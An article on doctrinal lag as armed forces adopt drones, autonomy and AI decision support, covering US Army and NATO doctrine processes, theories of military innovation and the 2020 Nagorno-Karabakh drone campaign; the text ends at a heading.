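# Doctrinal lag in armed forces taking up drones, autonomy and AI decision support

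## What military doctrine is and how it can lag

Military doctrine is the approved body of principles, tactics and procedures an armed force teaches and uses in its operations. Doctrinal lag is the delay before doctrine takes account of something new, such as a weapon the force has begun to use or a way of fighting a rival has mastered. The subject has drawn attention in the 2020s because armed forces have taken up small drones, weapons that perform some tasks without a person directing them, and artificial intelligence (AI) software that recommends targets. They can buy such equipment within months, but deciding how to use it and teaching every unit to do so can take years.

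### Definitions

Soldiers use the word "doctrine" loosely. John Spencer, then a US Army major, asked cadets, fellow officers and a few superiors what Army doctrine was, and reported for the Modern War Institute at West Point that their answers varied surprisingly widely. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), which explains what the Army's other manuals are for, includes two casual definitions: the opinion of the senior officer present, and whatever 51 percent of the force does.

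The Army officially defines doctrine as "fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, and terms and symbols", which forces use to conduct operations and guide their actions. Under the same definition, the Secretary of the Army must have approved this material through an official called the Administrative Assistant. If one battalion finds a better way to hide its vehicles from drones, the Army counts that as a best practice or a lesson learned until it authenticates the method, even if soldiers already call it a technique.

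NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine Development* (2019), the alliance's guide for people who write doctrine, defines it more briefly as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions in support of ...". Under both definitions, doctrine is authoritative but requires judgement in application.

How much judgement depends on the kind of material. The Army sorts its doctrine into five:

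- Principles are basic rules, for instance that every operation should aim at a clearly defined and achievable goal.
- Tactics are the arrangement of forces in relation to each other, such as an advance with a security force ahead of the main body.
- Techniques are ways of doing a task that soldiers may adapt. In bounding overwatch, one group moves while another covers it.
- Procedures are fixed steps that soldiers complete the same way every time, like the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation.
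- Terms and symbols are the shared vocabulary of orders and maps, and soldiers must use them as defined.

Most doctrine leaves room for choice. The Army makes it binding where the law requires it, where everyone must use the same terms and report formats, and where units must follow control measures, such as boundaries between units, to prevent fratricide (mistaken attacks on their own side).

### Concepts, policy, rules of engagement and training

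A concept is a proposal for how a force might do something in a significantly different way, usually 5 to 15 years ahead, and the U.S. Army runs tests to decide which concepts to keep. Doctrine covers what forces can do with the people and equipment they have now or will have very soon. NATO makes the same distinction. Its Warfighting Capstone Concept looks 20 years ahead, while its *Allied Joint Doctrine* sets out how allied forces operate today. An army can publish a concept for drone swarms while its infantry has no agreed way to use a single drone. The U.S. Army warns in its primer that adopting unproven concepts hastily wastes resources and can end in failed operations, while failing to adopt validated ones can lock the force into ineffective practices.

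Policy determines what a force must and must not do. It assigns tasks, prescribes capabilities and often sets political objectives. An order to give every infantry squad attack drones by a certain date is policy, while guidance on how the squad should carry, fly and protect them is doctrine.

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. Commanders can tighten or loosen them for a particular operation or during one. A drone crew might know from doctrine how to find and strike a truck but still have to check its rules of engagement to learn whether it may strike a particular truck that day.

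People learn doctrine through training, and NATO treats doctrine as the common baseline from which commanders set training standards. Troops sometimes depart from doctrine in an exercise to try out a concept. NATO wants them to understand that the departure is only for the experiment, because they could otherwise return home with an unapproved method.

### From capstone manual to techniques publication

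The US Army arranges its doctrine in layers. The top layer is Army doctrine publications, which contain the fundamental principles and are headed by two "capstone" volumes, one on the Army itself and one on operations. Field manuals come next and describe the principles, tactics and procedures the Army uses in operations. Army techniques publications are the most detailed and describe ways to do specific tasks. Where two publications conflict, the higher layer takes precedence. The Army expects the upper layers to change rarely and the techniques publications to change quickly.

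Lag can differ between layers of doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the Army had yet to publish its techniques manual on the tactical use of small drones. A year earlier it had updated Field Manual 3-0, which it calls its capstone operations manual, and added the instruction to "protect against constant observation". A platoon leader therefore had approved doctrine on being watched by drones but none yet on how to use the platoon's own. Other techniques publications have covered defense against drones. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Thunderbolt's Foundation* lists new material on countering drones and on electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating an opponent's radio links and sensors) among the changes to the tank platoon manual.

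Army doctrine is also part of a wider body of doctrine. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is responsible for the joint doctrine that all the US services share, and NATO writes doctrine for its members. Britain adopts NATO publications unchanged where it can, adds national passages where its approach differs, and writes its own only where no NATO text is suitable. When a NATO publication is out of date, a member that relies on it in this way has outdated doctrine too.

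Much of what soldiers read about drones falls outside these layers or at their edge. In September 2026 the US military's joint task force for drone defence released a handbook on how to spot, react to and hide from drones (Nieberg, 2026, *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from drones*). In October the Army's vice chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, issued a 46-page guide called *How The Army Fights*. Peck (2026), in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, summarises its approach as disrupting the enemy's command and control, striking with firepower, assaulting with ground troops and continuing to function under the enemy's reply. Guides like these can reach soldiers well before a manual does. A senior officer's signature does not by itself make a guide doctrine, which requires the approval described above, but a unit without a manual may still rely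 on it.

### What has to change along with doctrine

The Army approaches a problem through seven categories of change, which it abbreviates as DOTMLPF: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, and facilities. NATO uses almost the same list and adds interoperability, the ability of allied forces to work together. Small attack drones touch all seven:

- Doctrine: the manual on how to use them.
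- Organisation: which level of unit holds them.
- Training: how operators learn to fly, above all when an enemy is jamming the signal.
- Materiel: the drones themselves, with their batteries and controllers.
- Leadership and education: commanders who know what a drone crew can and cannot do for them.
- Personnel: specialists. The Army is creating a robotics technician job whose holders will advise commanders on using autonomous systems, as Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, reported.
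- Facilities: ranges and airspace where units may fly, fire and jam.

The Army usually turns to doctrine first because it is often the easiest and quickest category to change. In its primer, the Army says that changes in other categories may not have their full effect without a significant change in doctrine, and that the most important thing a new technology brings is often the doctrine for using it.

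### Three technologies and the questions they raise

The simplest of the new equipment is the remotely piloted drone. A soldier flies the cheap attack version, the FPV (first-person view) drone, by watching the picture from its camera, and steers it into a target such as a parked vehicle. A person makes every decision, so the questions for doctrine are who carries the drones, how many, and with how much practice. In Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026), Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's drone transformation at its Aviation Center of Excellence, wondered whether soldiers could carry 20 attack drones or only about five. He also said that operating an armed FPV drone takes a great deal of skill, unlike operating a cargo drone that ferries rations.

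Officers disagree even on which units should have drones. The Pentagon had ordered attack drones for every squad, the Army's basic infantry team of about nine soldiers. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reported that a leader of the division nonetheless ruled them out for squads and the smaller teams within them. The Army was finding at the time that there was a limit to how many uncrewed systems a unit could handle. Large numbers of drones also make airspace harder to manage. The U.S. Army's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* contains a forecast that each manoeuvre brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, will soon employ hundreds of drones. Those drones must share low-altitude airspace with helicopters and artillery shells.

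An autonomous function is a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, that a weapon performs without a person directing it at that moment. In terminal guidance, for example, the pilot flies a drone to within sight of a truck and marks it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the video link. Doctrine writers now have to decide what a soldier may hand over to the software and under which conditions, including how close friendly troops may be when the pilot gives up control and who may authorise an attack that nobody can call off. Much of this falls in the part of doctrine that the Army makes binding, because a wrong decision can kill its own people.

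An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argues for "smart pilots and dumb drones" because each added layer of autonomy raises a drone's price, and commanders hesitate to risk losing expensive ones. This argument weakens if guidance software becomes cheap. The piece also argues that a poorly trained operator gets little out of an advanced drone, which does not depend on price.

AI decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action but leaves the decision to people. For example, a program might go through hours of drone video, mark everything that looks like an artillery piece and put the likeliest at the top of an officer's list. Doctrine writers have to settle what evidence the officer should check, how long to take, and what to do when a report from a scout on the ground contradicts the list. They also have to allow for automation bias, the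 tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. This guidance belongs in the manuals on staff work and targeting, but it is easy to overlook because new software can arrive as an update to a computer the staff already uses.

### Internal and external lag

"Doctrinal lag" can mean either of two measurements, and a force can score well on one and badly on the other.

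Internal lag = the date on which settled doctrine reaches units, minus the date on which units first use the equipment.

External lag = the date on which a force can fight in a given way, minus the date on which its rival could.

Internal lag compares a force with its own equipment, and it ends only when units have learned the doctrine. In the British passages of the NATO guide, a lesson from operations similarly counts as learned only when it has entered doctrine and reached people through education and training. Publication is too early an endpoint, since the U.S. Army estimates that a change often takes up to five years to permeate the force. External lag compares a force with one named rival in one way of fighting, and it is negative when the force is ahead. An army may therefore trail its neighbour in drone attack and lead it in drone defence.

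In a hypothetical example, a northern army's squads can fight with FPV drones from 2022. A southern army runs trials, buys its first drones in 2028 and trains its squads on settled doctrine in 2029. Its internal lag is one year and its external lag is seven. Before 2028 it has no internal lag, because it has no drones for doctrine to cover, but it falls further behind the northern army every year. The northern army trails no other army, but if its crews are still working from habit and word of mouth in 2026, its internal lag is already four years.

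Now suppose the southern government panics and buys the drones in 2025. Its squads improvise and can fight passably with them by 2027. The doctrine writers have to choose among the methods that different units have invented, and they still finish in 2029. External lag falls from seven years to five, but internal lag, the time soldiers use the drones without settled doctrine, rises from one year to four. If the early experience had helped the writers finish sooner, internal lag would have risen less.

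That last possibility is the US Army's reason for working in this order. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office at Fort Leavenworth, told the Army's news service that most of the past year's effort had gone into fielding drones and learning to use them, and that the Army could better determine what to write as units gained expertise. By late September 2026 it had enough small attack drones for every squad but still had a gap in operator training, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Delivering drones does not end external lag, which, as the term is used here, lasts until units can fight with them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* that adopting a technology matters more in war than acquiring it, and points to Ukrainian drone crews who outperformed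 American troops in an exercise in Germany in 2026.

Neither measurement is exact. "First use" may mean a trial by one battalion or issue to the whole army, which can be years apart. A rival does not announce when its units became competent. For AI software that arrives in updates, a force may not even have a clear starting date of its own. The measurements are most useful for comparing two plans or two forces on the same basis.

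Internal and external lag carry different dangers. During a long internal lag, soldiers have weapons or rely on software without agreed procedures, which can lead to accidents, such as a drone hitting a friendly vehicle or a recommendation going unchecked. A long external lag affects how rivals act towards each other. A stronger opponent may see an opening to attack, and the side that trails may strike early for fear of losing its weapons, or rush to buy more. Delaying a purchase until the manual is ready lowers the risk of accidents but may increase the dangers of external lag, while buying at once can do the reverse.

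## How doctrine is revised and why it takes years

The history of the US Army's capstone operations manual gives a rough idea of how long a government should expect to wait if it wants a manual ready before a weapon is fielded. By the Army's count, 22 editions came out between 1905 and 2019, about five years apart on average. Five of them appeared less than a year after the previous edition, but the Army issued no new edition between 1923 and 1939.

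The years between editions of a manual cover only part of the work of changing doctrine. People have to notice that something has changed, agree on what to write about it, and then teach the new doctrine to hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

### From a unit's discovery to common practice

In the earlier example, a battalion finds a better way to hide its vehicles from drones. Its officers report the method, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects such reports, may put it in a handbook. Soldiers can use a handbook at once, but handbooks also go out of date. In September 2025 the U.S. Army released the centre's handbook on airspace for small drones, which updated a guide from June 2005.

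The Army's doctrine writers also look for lessons themselves. *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that Richard Creed's office at Fort Leavenworth receives weekly updates from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine. The office's writers also study data from exercises in which units try out new equipment.

Someone then has to decide whether the battalion's method justifies a change in doctrine. The U.S. Army treats a change in how an enemy fights as a reason to revise doctrine quickly, often immediately. A better way to do a task must add significant value to justify a revision, because every change takes training time and other resources.

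Creed's office, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, usually writes the doctrine on broad subjects. The Centers of Excellence, each responsible for a field such as manoeuvre or firepower, write the more detailed publications. The Maneuver Center is preparing the manual on using small drones, and the Fires Center is revising the one on defeating them. Creed told the U.S. Army's news service that a new techniques publication prompts his staff to review the broader field manuals.

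The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate controls the steps that all Army manuals share. In 2016 it listed a division that managed editing, quality control and publishing, kept the master plan of what to write, and trained new authors. The division also managed "staffing", which means sending a draft for comment to the organisations it affects. For an important manual this can take several rounds. In May 2021 six retired generals spent a week reviewing a draft of Field Manual 3-0, the operations manual. According to *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow’s Army doctrine* (Stenson, 2021), the Army still expected several more versions before publication in mid-2022.

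After the Army publishes new doctrine, its schools rewrite their courses, and soldiers have to learn which old instructions no longer apply. The U.S. Army estimates that a major change may take five years to spread through the whole force, and that the force often needs one to three of those years to understand it fully. Until then, two units working side by side may use the same term differently. Writing the doctrine can add years. Roosevelt reported in *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* that the Army spent three years developing Field Manual 5-0, on planning and running operations. A revision that took that long to write and the full five years to spread would reach the last unit eight years after work began.

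McBirney, Hallmark and colleagues (2021) at RAND, a US research institute, judged the process more favorably, although they were looking for faults in how the Army makes changes. In *A Review of U.S. Army Non-Materiel Capability-Development Processes*, they found that the Army had revised half of its doctrine in the previous eight years, and they judged the process formal, followed and effective. The Army does seem to follow its own procedure, but that pace is still slow for anything to do with drones. At that rate, the Army would need about sixteen years to revise every publication, even if it revised none of them twice.

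### A 300-day timetable

The doctrine that all the US services share has a published schedule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) introduced a 300-day target for revising a joint publication. The main steps are:

1. The Joint Staff's doctrine division circulates a directive on what the revision should cover. The services, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations) and other members have 28 days to comment. The division and the publication's sponsors answer the comments within ten working days, and a working group reviews the result.
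2. A writing team produces the draft in 90 days.
3. The division coordinates the draft for about 120 days. Members comment during the first 60. The sponsor then proposes to accept, modify or reject each comment, and a working group settles the disputes.
4. Editors prepare the version for signature.

Agreeing on the text gets more time than writing it. A working group member that refuses to accept a passage can file a "critical" comment, backed by a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. Acceptable grounds include a conflict with the law of war and wording that might lead to friendly fire. The group tries for consensus, but any voting member can call a vote, and a member that loses can appeal as far as the Joint Chiefs. This takes time, but it lets an air force catch an army procedure that would endanger its aircraft.

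The 300 days exclude the assessment of the old publication, which comes first, and the legal review and signature, which come afterwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also created a 100-day process for limited changes and kept an urgent one for dangers to personnel and similar cases. In an urgent change, staff have seven working days to accept the request, normally fourteen days to draft the text and three working days to collect comments. A working group then meets within ten working days. If every step took its full time, the change would be ready for approval in about six weeks.

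### Agreement among NATO members

NATO has to reach agreement among countries as well as among services. The NATO Standardization Office (2018) divides the work into seven phases. Members identify a need, and NATO validates it and assigns the task. A working group under a "custodian", the country or body responsible for the text, writes study drafts until it has a final one. Members then ratify the text, NATO issues it, national forces put it into use, and the group reviews it. Member states even had to approve the guide to writing joint doctrine in a standardisation board before NATO issued the 2019 edition.

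Each country also runs its own review. In the United States, a programme manager on the Joint Staff oversees the review and ratification of the top two levels of NATO joint doctrine, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate has had its own division to check NATO publications against Army doctrine. A NATO text on drones has to satisfy national officials who are revising their own manuals at the same time, and the more countries NATO waits for, the more the slowest reply can delay the text. Once the text is approved, troops still have to learn the new doctrine.

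### Thirteen years to AirLand Battle

The best-known American revision of the late Cold War took far longer than any of these schedules. In 1973 the Army, coming out of Vietnam and finding that Soviet forces had modernised in the meantime, began rethinking how to fight them. The resulting doctrine, AirLand Battle, was based on initiative, agility, depth and synchronisation. According to *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, the 1976 and 1982 editions of the Army's operations manual fell short, and the 1986 edition, published thirteen years after the work began, was "right enough".

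During those thirteen years, units had a manual to train on from 1976 and a better one from 1982, so the Army was correcting its doctrine in public. An Army study after the 1991 Gulf War found that the 1986 manual had matched the conditions of that war remarkably well. Some of the manual's ideas had been so far ahead of the Army's equipment that many officers balked at applying them in full. AUSA considers the study's praise too generous, because the 1989 invasion of Panama had already raised problems that AirLand Battle did not cover.

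Unlike drone doctrine, the long effort also had the advantage of a single known opponent, the Soviet army, which did not change its methods every few weeks.

### Fifteen software cycles between two editions

The interval between editions of the Army's manual on countering drones, ATP 3-01.81, fell from six years and four months to 21 months. The Federation of American Scientists reported the release of an edition dated 13 April 2017 (FAS, 2017). The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) replaced it in August 2023. The next edition came out in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025). By March 2026 the Army was revising the manual again.

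Suppose that drone makers change their software every six weeks, an assumption for the sake of the example. The number of software cycles between two editions is the time between the editions divided by the length of a cycle:

91 weeks ÷ 6 weeks ≈ 15 cycles.

For the earlier gap, from 2017 to 2023, the same sum gives about 55.

Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily, according to *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, a paper from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Their tactics change more slowly, and those of larger formations change more slowly still.

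| What changes | How often | Rounds of change in 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Drone software in Ukrainian units | Often daily | Up to about 640 |
| Drone software in the example | Every six weeks | About 15 |
| Tactics of individual units | Every one to two weeks | About 45 to 90 |
| Tactics that combine infantry, armour and other arms | Every two to three months | About 7 to 10 |

The software figures exaggerate the problem. An update that lets a drone switch radio frequencies may defeat a particular jammer, but troops still need to hide, spread out and post someone to watch the sky. The May 2025 manual covers how to plan a layered defence with active and passive techniques, and how to build these techniques into training. Much of that can stay valid through many software updates. The last row is a fairer test of a manual for brigades and smaller units, but seven to ten missed rounds of change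 is still a lot.

A manual also starts to go out of date before soldiers see it. If the Army spent as long on comments as the joint process allows, four months would pass between the finished draft and the agreed text, which is nearly three of the six-week cycles.

### Why armed forces change slowly

Scholars disagree about why armed forces are slow to change doctrine. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argued that services left to themselves tend to keep the doctrine they have, and that civilian leaders push them to change when a threat grows. British ministers, for instance, pressed the Royal Air Force to build up its fighter defences when many of its senior officers preferred bombers. According to the Lowy Institute's summary of Posen's argument, part of the difficulty is that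 peacetime promotion tends to reward officers who share the existing view.

Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve an uncrewed system from one to two years to as little as two weeks, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). The push came from below as well as from above. Some of Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they looked low-tech, but demand from the front line changed their minds.

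Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, looked for the cause inside the services. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argued that a new way of fighting takes hold in peacetime when senior officers give the people who practise it a path to high rank. Such a change can take as long as a career. The US Navy's early aviators had a reason to stay in flying because, from 1926, the law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation. Congress passed that law, so the example also supports Posen. The Army's new robotics technicians will advise commanders, but if Rosen's argument applies to drones, whether people with their skills can become commanders may matter more in the long run.

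*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that the way an innovation spreads among armed forces depends on its financial intensity, or how much money adoption takes, and the organisational capital it requires, or how much capacity for internal change adoption takes. Horowitz calls this "adoption-capacity theory". Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and organisational capital. Most navies gave up on matching the American carriers and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten those carriers instead.

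Small drones are more like another of Horowitz's cases, suicide bombing. It was cheap but required a group to reorganise, and al-Qaeda adopted it while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Horowitz argues that groups with more layers of decision and more people who can block a change have more trouble shifting tactics. FPV drones are also cheap by military standards, so a large army with many offices that must agree could likewise fall behind a poorer and simpler one. Newcomers may even benefit from starting late. Germany gained on Britain in the race to build dreadnoughts partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

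The Lowy Institute draws on the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects errors but keeps its assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions those assumptions. An army that adds a new jammer to its counter-drone manual is engaged in single-loop learning. It begins double-loop learning when it asks whether its tanks should still gather in large groups where drones can see them. The Lowy Institute considers armed forces typical single-loop learners. It also says Western doctrine cycles last decades, which is too long for the US Army's operations manual, whose cycle averages five years. Its stronger point is that an army can publish doctrine on time without questioning its main assumptions.

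Jake Steckler, who served as a US Army aviation officer in a squadron that paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, writes that from 2014 the Army used the Shadow mainly as an extra sensor for helicopter crews. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could, and some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024. Officers had improved the pairing without asking whether helicopters should be at its centre. They were also slow to drop a method that had failed, and an army that moved quickly but could not admit mistakes would have the same problem.

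Steckler places such habits among eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI, with autonomous drones as the test case:

- Technical problems: small drones cannot easily carry the computers and sensors that reliable autonomy needs.
- Cultural inertia: people prefer familiar equipment and methods, as in the Apache case.
- Bureaucratic processes: rules on requirements, contracts and funding slow each step.
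- Political obstacles: congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone to pay for a newer one.
- Industrial challenges: American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.
- Testing and evaluation: the Navy first flew its Fire Scout helicopter drone in 2013 and cleared it for operations in 2019.
- Integration: units need organisation, training, airspace rules, supplies and doctrine for the new equipment.
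- Oversight: people must approve attacks. Pilots reported waits of five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Doctrine belongs to the seventh group, but its absence can hold up equipment that is otherwise ready. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler, citing a defence official, blames missing doctrine and training. The framework, which is based on interviews and Steckler's own service, is a good guide to where delays arise, but it does not include estimates of how many months each bottleneck adds.

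The counter-drone manual fits Posen's argument fairly well, since the Army revised it much sooner once the war in Ukraine had made the threat clear. But one manual is not enough to settle the question, and the Army also gained money, new offices and officers with drone experience in the same years, any of which could have sped up the revision.

### The case for waiting

Some delay is deliberate, because the U.S. Army changes doctrine when practice changes. This is why Creed argues that units must gain experience before his writers can settle the text. The Army's primer calls doctrine "inherently conservative". An army can't back many doubtful ideas in the hope that one succeeds, as an investor can, because an army that guesses wrong loses soldiers and has few ways to test an idea without a war. A squad that learned a drone drill from an untested manual would have to unlearn it, and would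 trust the next manual less.

Haste has hurt American troops before. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam and which often failed in marines' hands. Steckler wants to remove most of the eight bottlenecks but keep testing and oversight and modernise them.

Political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that innovation can make a force worse at fighting, especially when its commitments outgrow its resources. A service in that position gambles on a new capability and cuts older ones to fund it before it knows whether the new one works. In war, the new capability cannot do the job alone, the enemy exploits the gaps, and units have to recover the methods they gave up.

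Kuo's main case is the British army's preparation for tank warfare. After the First World War the army had a larger empire to garrison and far less money. It placed great hopes in the tank, and it entered the Second World War with armoured brigades that were almost all tanks and were expected to fight with hardly any help from infantry or artillery. The German army also built tank forces, but it gave them motorised infantry and guns, preserving the ways of combining arms it had worked out by 1918.

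When the two armies fought in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, British tank units repeatedly attacked without enough support and lost heavily to German anti-tank guns. They then had to relearn how to fight alongside infantry and artillery in the middle of the campaign. Both armies had innovated, but they differed in what they gave up in the process.

Kuo presents the comparison as a test of whether the theory is plausible, and it can't show more than that because the armies also differed in commanders, equipment and training. Kuo also acknowledges that Rosen searched extensively for clear cases of harmful innovation in the US military and found none. Kuo's warning applies to a force that cuts artillery or infantry to pay for drones, and much less to one that adds drones and keeps the rest. Steckler puts US defence spending in 2026 at a record of roughly $1 trillion, so the country's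 resources are not shrinking, although its commitments may be growing faster.

In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, argued against investing more in drones because it would start "taking away from manned platforms". Steckler quotes this as an example of a closed mind, and the Army's decade with the Shadow supports that reading. Kuo would probably read it differently, because Kuo's theory makes this a reasonable worry. Whether Lundy was wrong depends on how good the drones of 2016 were, and on what the Army would have given up to buy more of them.

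Both Creed's caution and Kuo's seem to clash with the Army's claim that doctrine is often the easiest and quickest thing to change. The Army is comparing doctrine with the other six categories, such as equipment, personnel and buildings, which can be very slow to change. According to Steckler, the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, from the start of research in 2013 to the final version in 2025. An office can rewrite a page of doctrine in weeks and, as the urgent joint process shows, get it approved nearly as fast. The Army's claim is sound for publishing doctrine but misleading for practice, because getting every unit to act on a new page takes years.

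The historian Michael Howard, whom the Army quotes in its primer, was tempted to declare that any peacetime doctrine is wrong, and that what counts is being able to "get it right quickly when the moment arrives". By that standard, an army that can quickly correct an outdated manual is better off than one that has a current manual but no fast way to revise it.

### Attempts to go faster

Some efforts to issue guidance faster bypass the manual, as the guides and handbooks of 2026 do. One of them, the counter-drone task force's quick reference guide, includes a warning that it is "not a substitute for doctrine" (quoted in Task & Purpose, 2026). Joint doctrine notes serve a similar purpose and can fill a gap temporarily without being approved doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow about 100 days to write one. Staff review each note every year and either move its content into a full publication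 or withdraw it, which helps keep outdated notes out of use.

Since 2026 the Army's doctrine writers have also used generative AI. The directorate trains all its staff in the basics, plans to have one expert in each doctrine division and is adding the subject to its course for new authors. It is also working with industry on a tool for doctrine writers, according to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026). The gains so far are small. A search tool finds historical examples among hundreds of texts, a task that could once take days. One writer who asked for help with an idea received three paragraphs and kept one sentence.

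More ambitious uses are starting. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, told Nieberg that he can give the software ten to thirty exercise reports and ask what they have in common, then search existing manuals for ideas that fit the pattern. This could shorten the time between collecting lessons and writing a first draft, when useful observations can easily go unread.

McMahan said the software's most common error is inventing a source, such as a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones that did not exist. In another case, according to Stenson, it wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the mistake only because they knew the subject. Frequent revision makes this kind of mistake more likely. There are now three editions of ATP 3-01.81 from 2017 onwards, and software that searches all of them could suggest a technique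 the Army has since dropped.

AI also speeds up only part of the process. In the joint timetable, writing takes 90 of the 300 days. If software halved that, a revision would take 255 days, or 15 percent less. Members would still need time to comment and agree, and soldiers would still need one to three years to understand a major change.

Creed requires people to check every line the software produces, so the time it saves depends on having experts free to do that. The directorate expects its planned tool to help most at the Centers of Excellence, where staff and time are often short. The offices that write the detailed drone manuals may therefore gain the most from the software but also have the fewest people to catch its mistakes.

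## Learning from another country's war: Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

An army at peace has to learn many of its lessons from other countries' wars. In the autumn of 2020 armies around the world watched Azerbaijan and Armenia fight for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September and had recovered much of the territory by 10 November, when Russia brokered a truce. Throughout the war Azerbaijan's defence ministry published videos of drones destroying Armenian tanks, guns and trucks.

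Foreign officers often looked for wars like this one to learn from. In a 2020 article for The Moscow Times, the military analyst Michael Kofman wrote that the United States was searching for defining conflicts, like the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, to guide its future spending. He thought the drones over Karabakh were more an evolution in air power than a revolution, though many others disagreed.

### How Azerbaijan prepared

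Azerbaijan spent far more on its military than Armenia did, about $2.2 billion in 2020 compared with $634 million, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. Russia was the largest arms supplier to both countries over the previous decade, but Azerbaijan bought its best drones elsewhere. From about 2015 Israel sold it Harops, loitering munitions that circle an area until they find a target and then dive on it. Turkey delivered at least five Bayraktar TB2s shortly before the war. A crew on the ground flies the TB2, a propeller-driven aircraft that carries small guided bombs and is much larger than an FPV drone.

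Turkey had already used the TB2 drone in Libya and Syria. In early 2020, in the Syrian province of Idlib, Turkish troops located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed the air defences, and used drones to bomb targets or send their coordinates to artillery. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, report that Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages. Air defences had also shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days.

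Azerbaijan's links with Turkey went back much further than the drones. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Turkey's Overlooked Role in the Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, the two countries signed a training agreement in 1992. Azerbaijani cadets and officers then studied at Turkish academies, and after 2010 each country's troops joined the other's exercises. The article ranks this cooperation above the drones as a cause of Azerbaijan's victory. It also argues for Turkey's value to NATO, so it may overstate Turkey's contribution.

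*The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that Azerbaijan bought its TB2 drones as late as June 2020. If so, it took them to war about three months later. That was hardly enough time to write its own doctrine, but it could borrow Turkey's. Turkey supplied advice and skilled troops, and by some accounts Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Azerbaijan's own doctrinal lag was probably short because it adopted Turkish practice along with the aircraft.

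### How a strike worked

At its most complete, an attack had five steps:

1. Azerbaijan fitted old Antonov An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front. Armenian crews who switched on their radars to track these decoys gave away their own positions.
2. Loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar signals hit those positions, while Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded radars that still worked.
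3. TB2s flew in above the reach of the older Armenian missiles and searched for targets with their cameras. Special forces on the ground also found targets and marked some with lasers.
4. The TB2's operator dropped a guided bomb from up to about eight kilometres away, or directed artillery, rockets or a loitering munition onto the target.
5. Azerbaijani ground troops attacked defenders who were running short of guns, reserves and supplies.

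Much of the military value of the earlier steps came from the last one. *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the approach to AirLand Battle, the American doctrine of the 1980s. Azerbaijan lost men mostly at the front, as attackers usually do, but Armenia lost them throughout the depth of its position, including in assembly areas and command posts.

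The war was less orderly than this list. Kofman and Nersisyan (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In*, describe three opening days of armoured assaults in which Azerbaijan lost dozens of vehicles for limited gains. They thought the drone campaign was an adaptation to that failure, whereas Calcara and colleagues emphasise Azerbaijan's skill in suppressing air defences. Both could be true, since Azerbaijan could have been ready to run an effective drone campaign and still have opened with armoured assaults.

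### What Armenia expected

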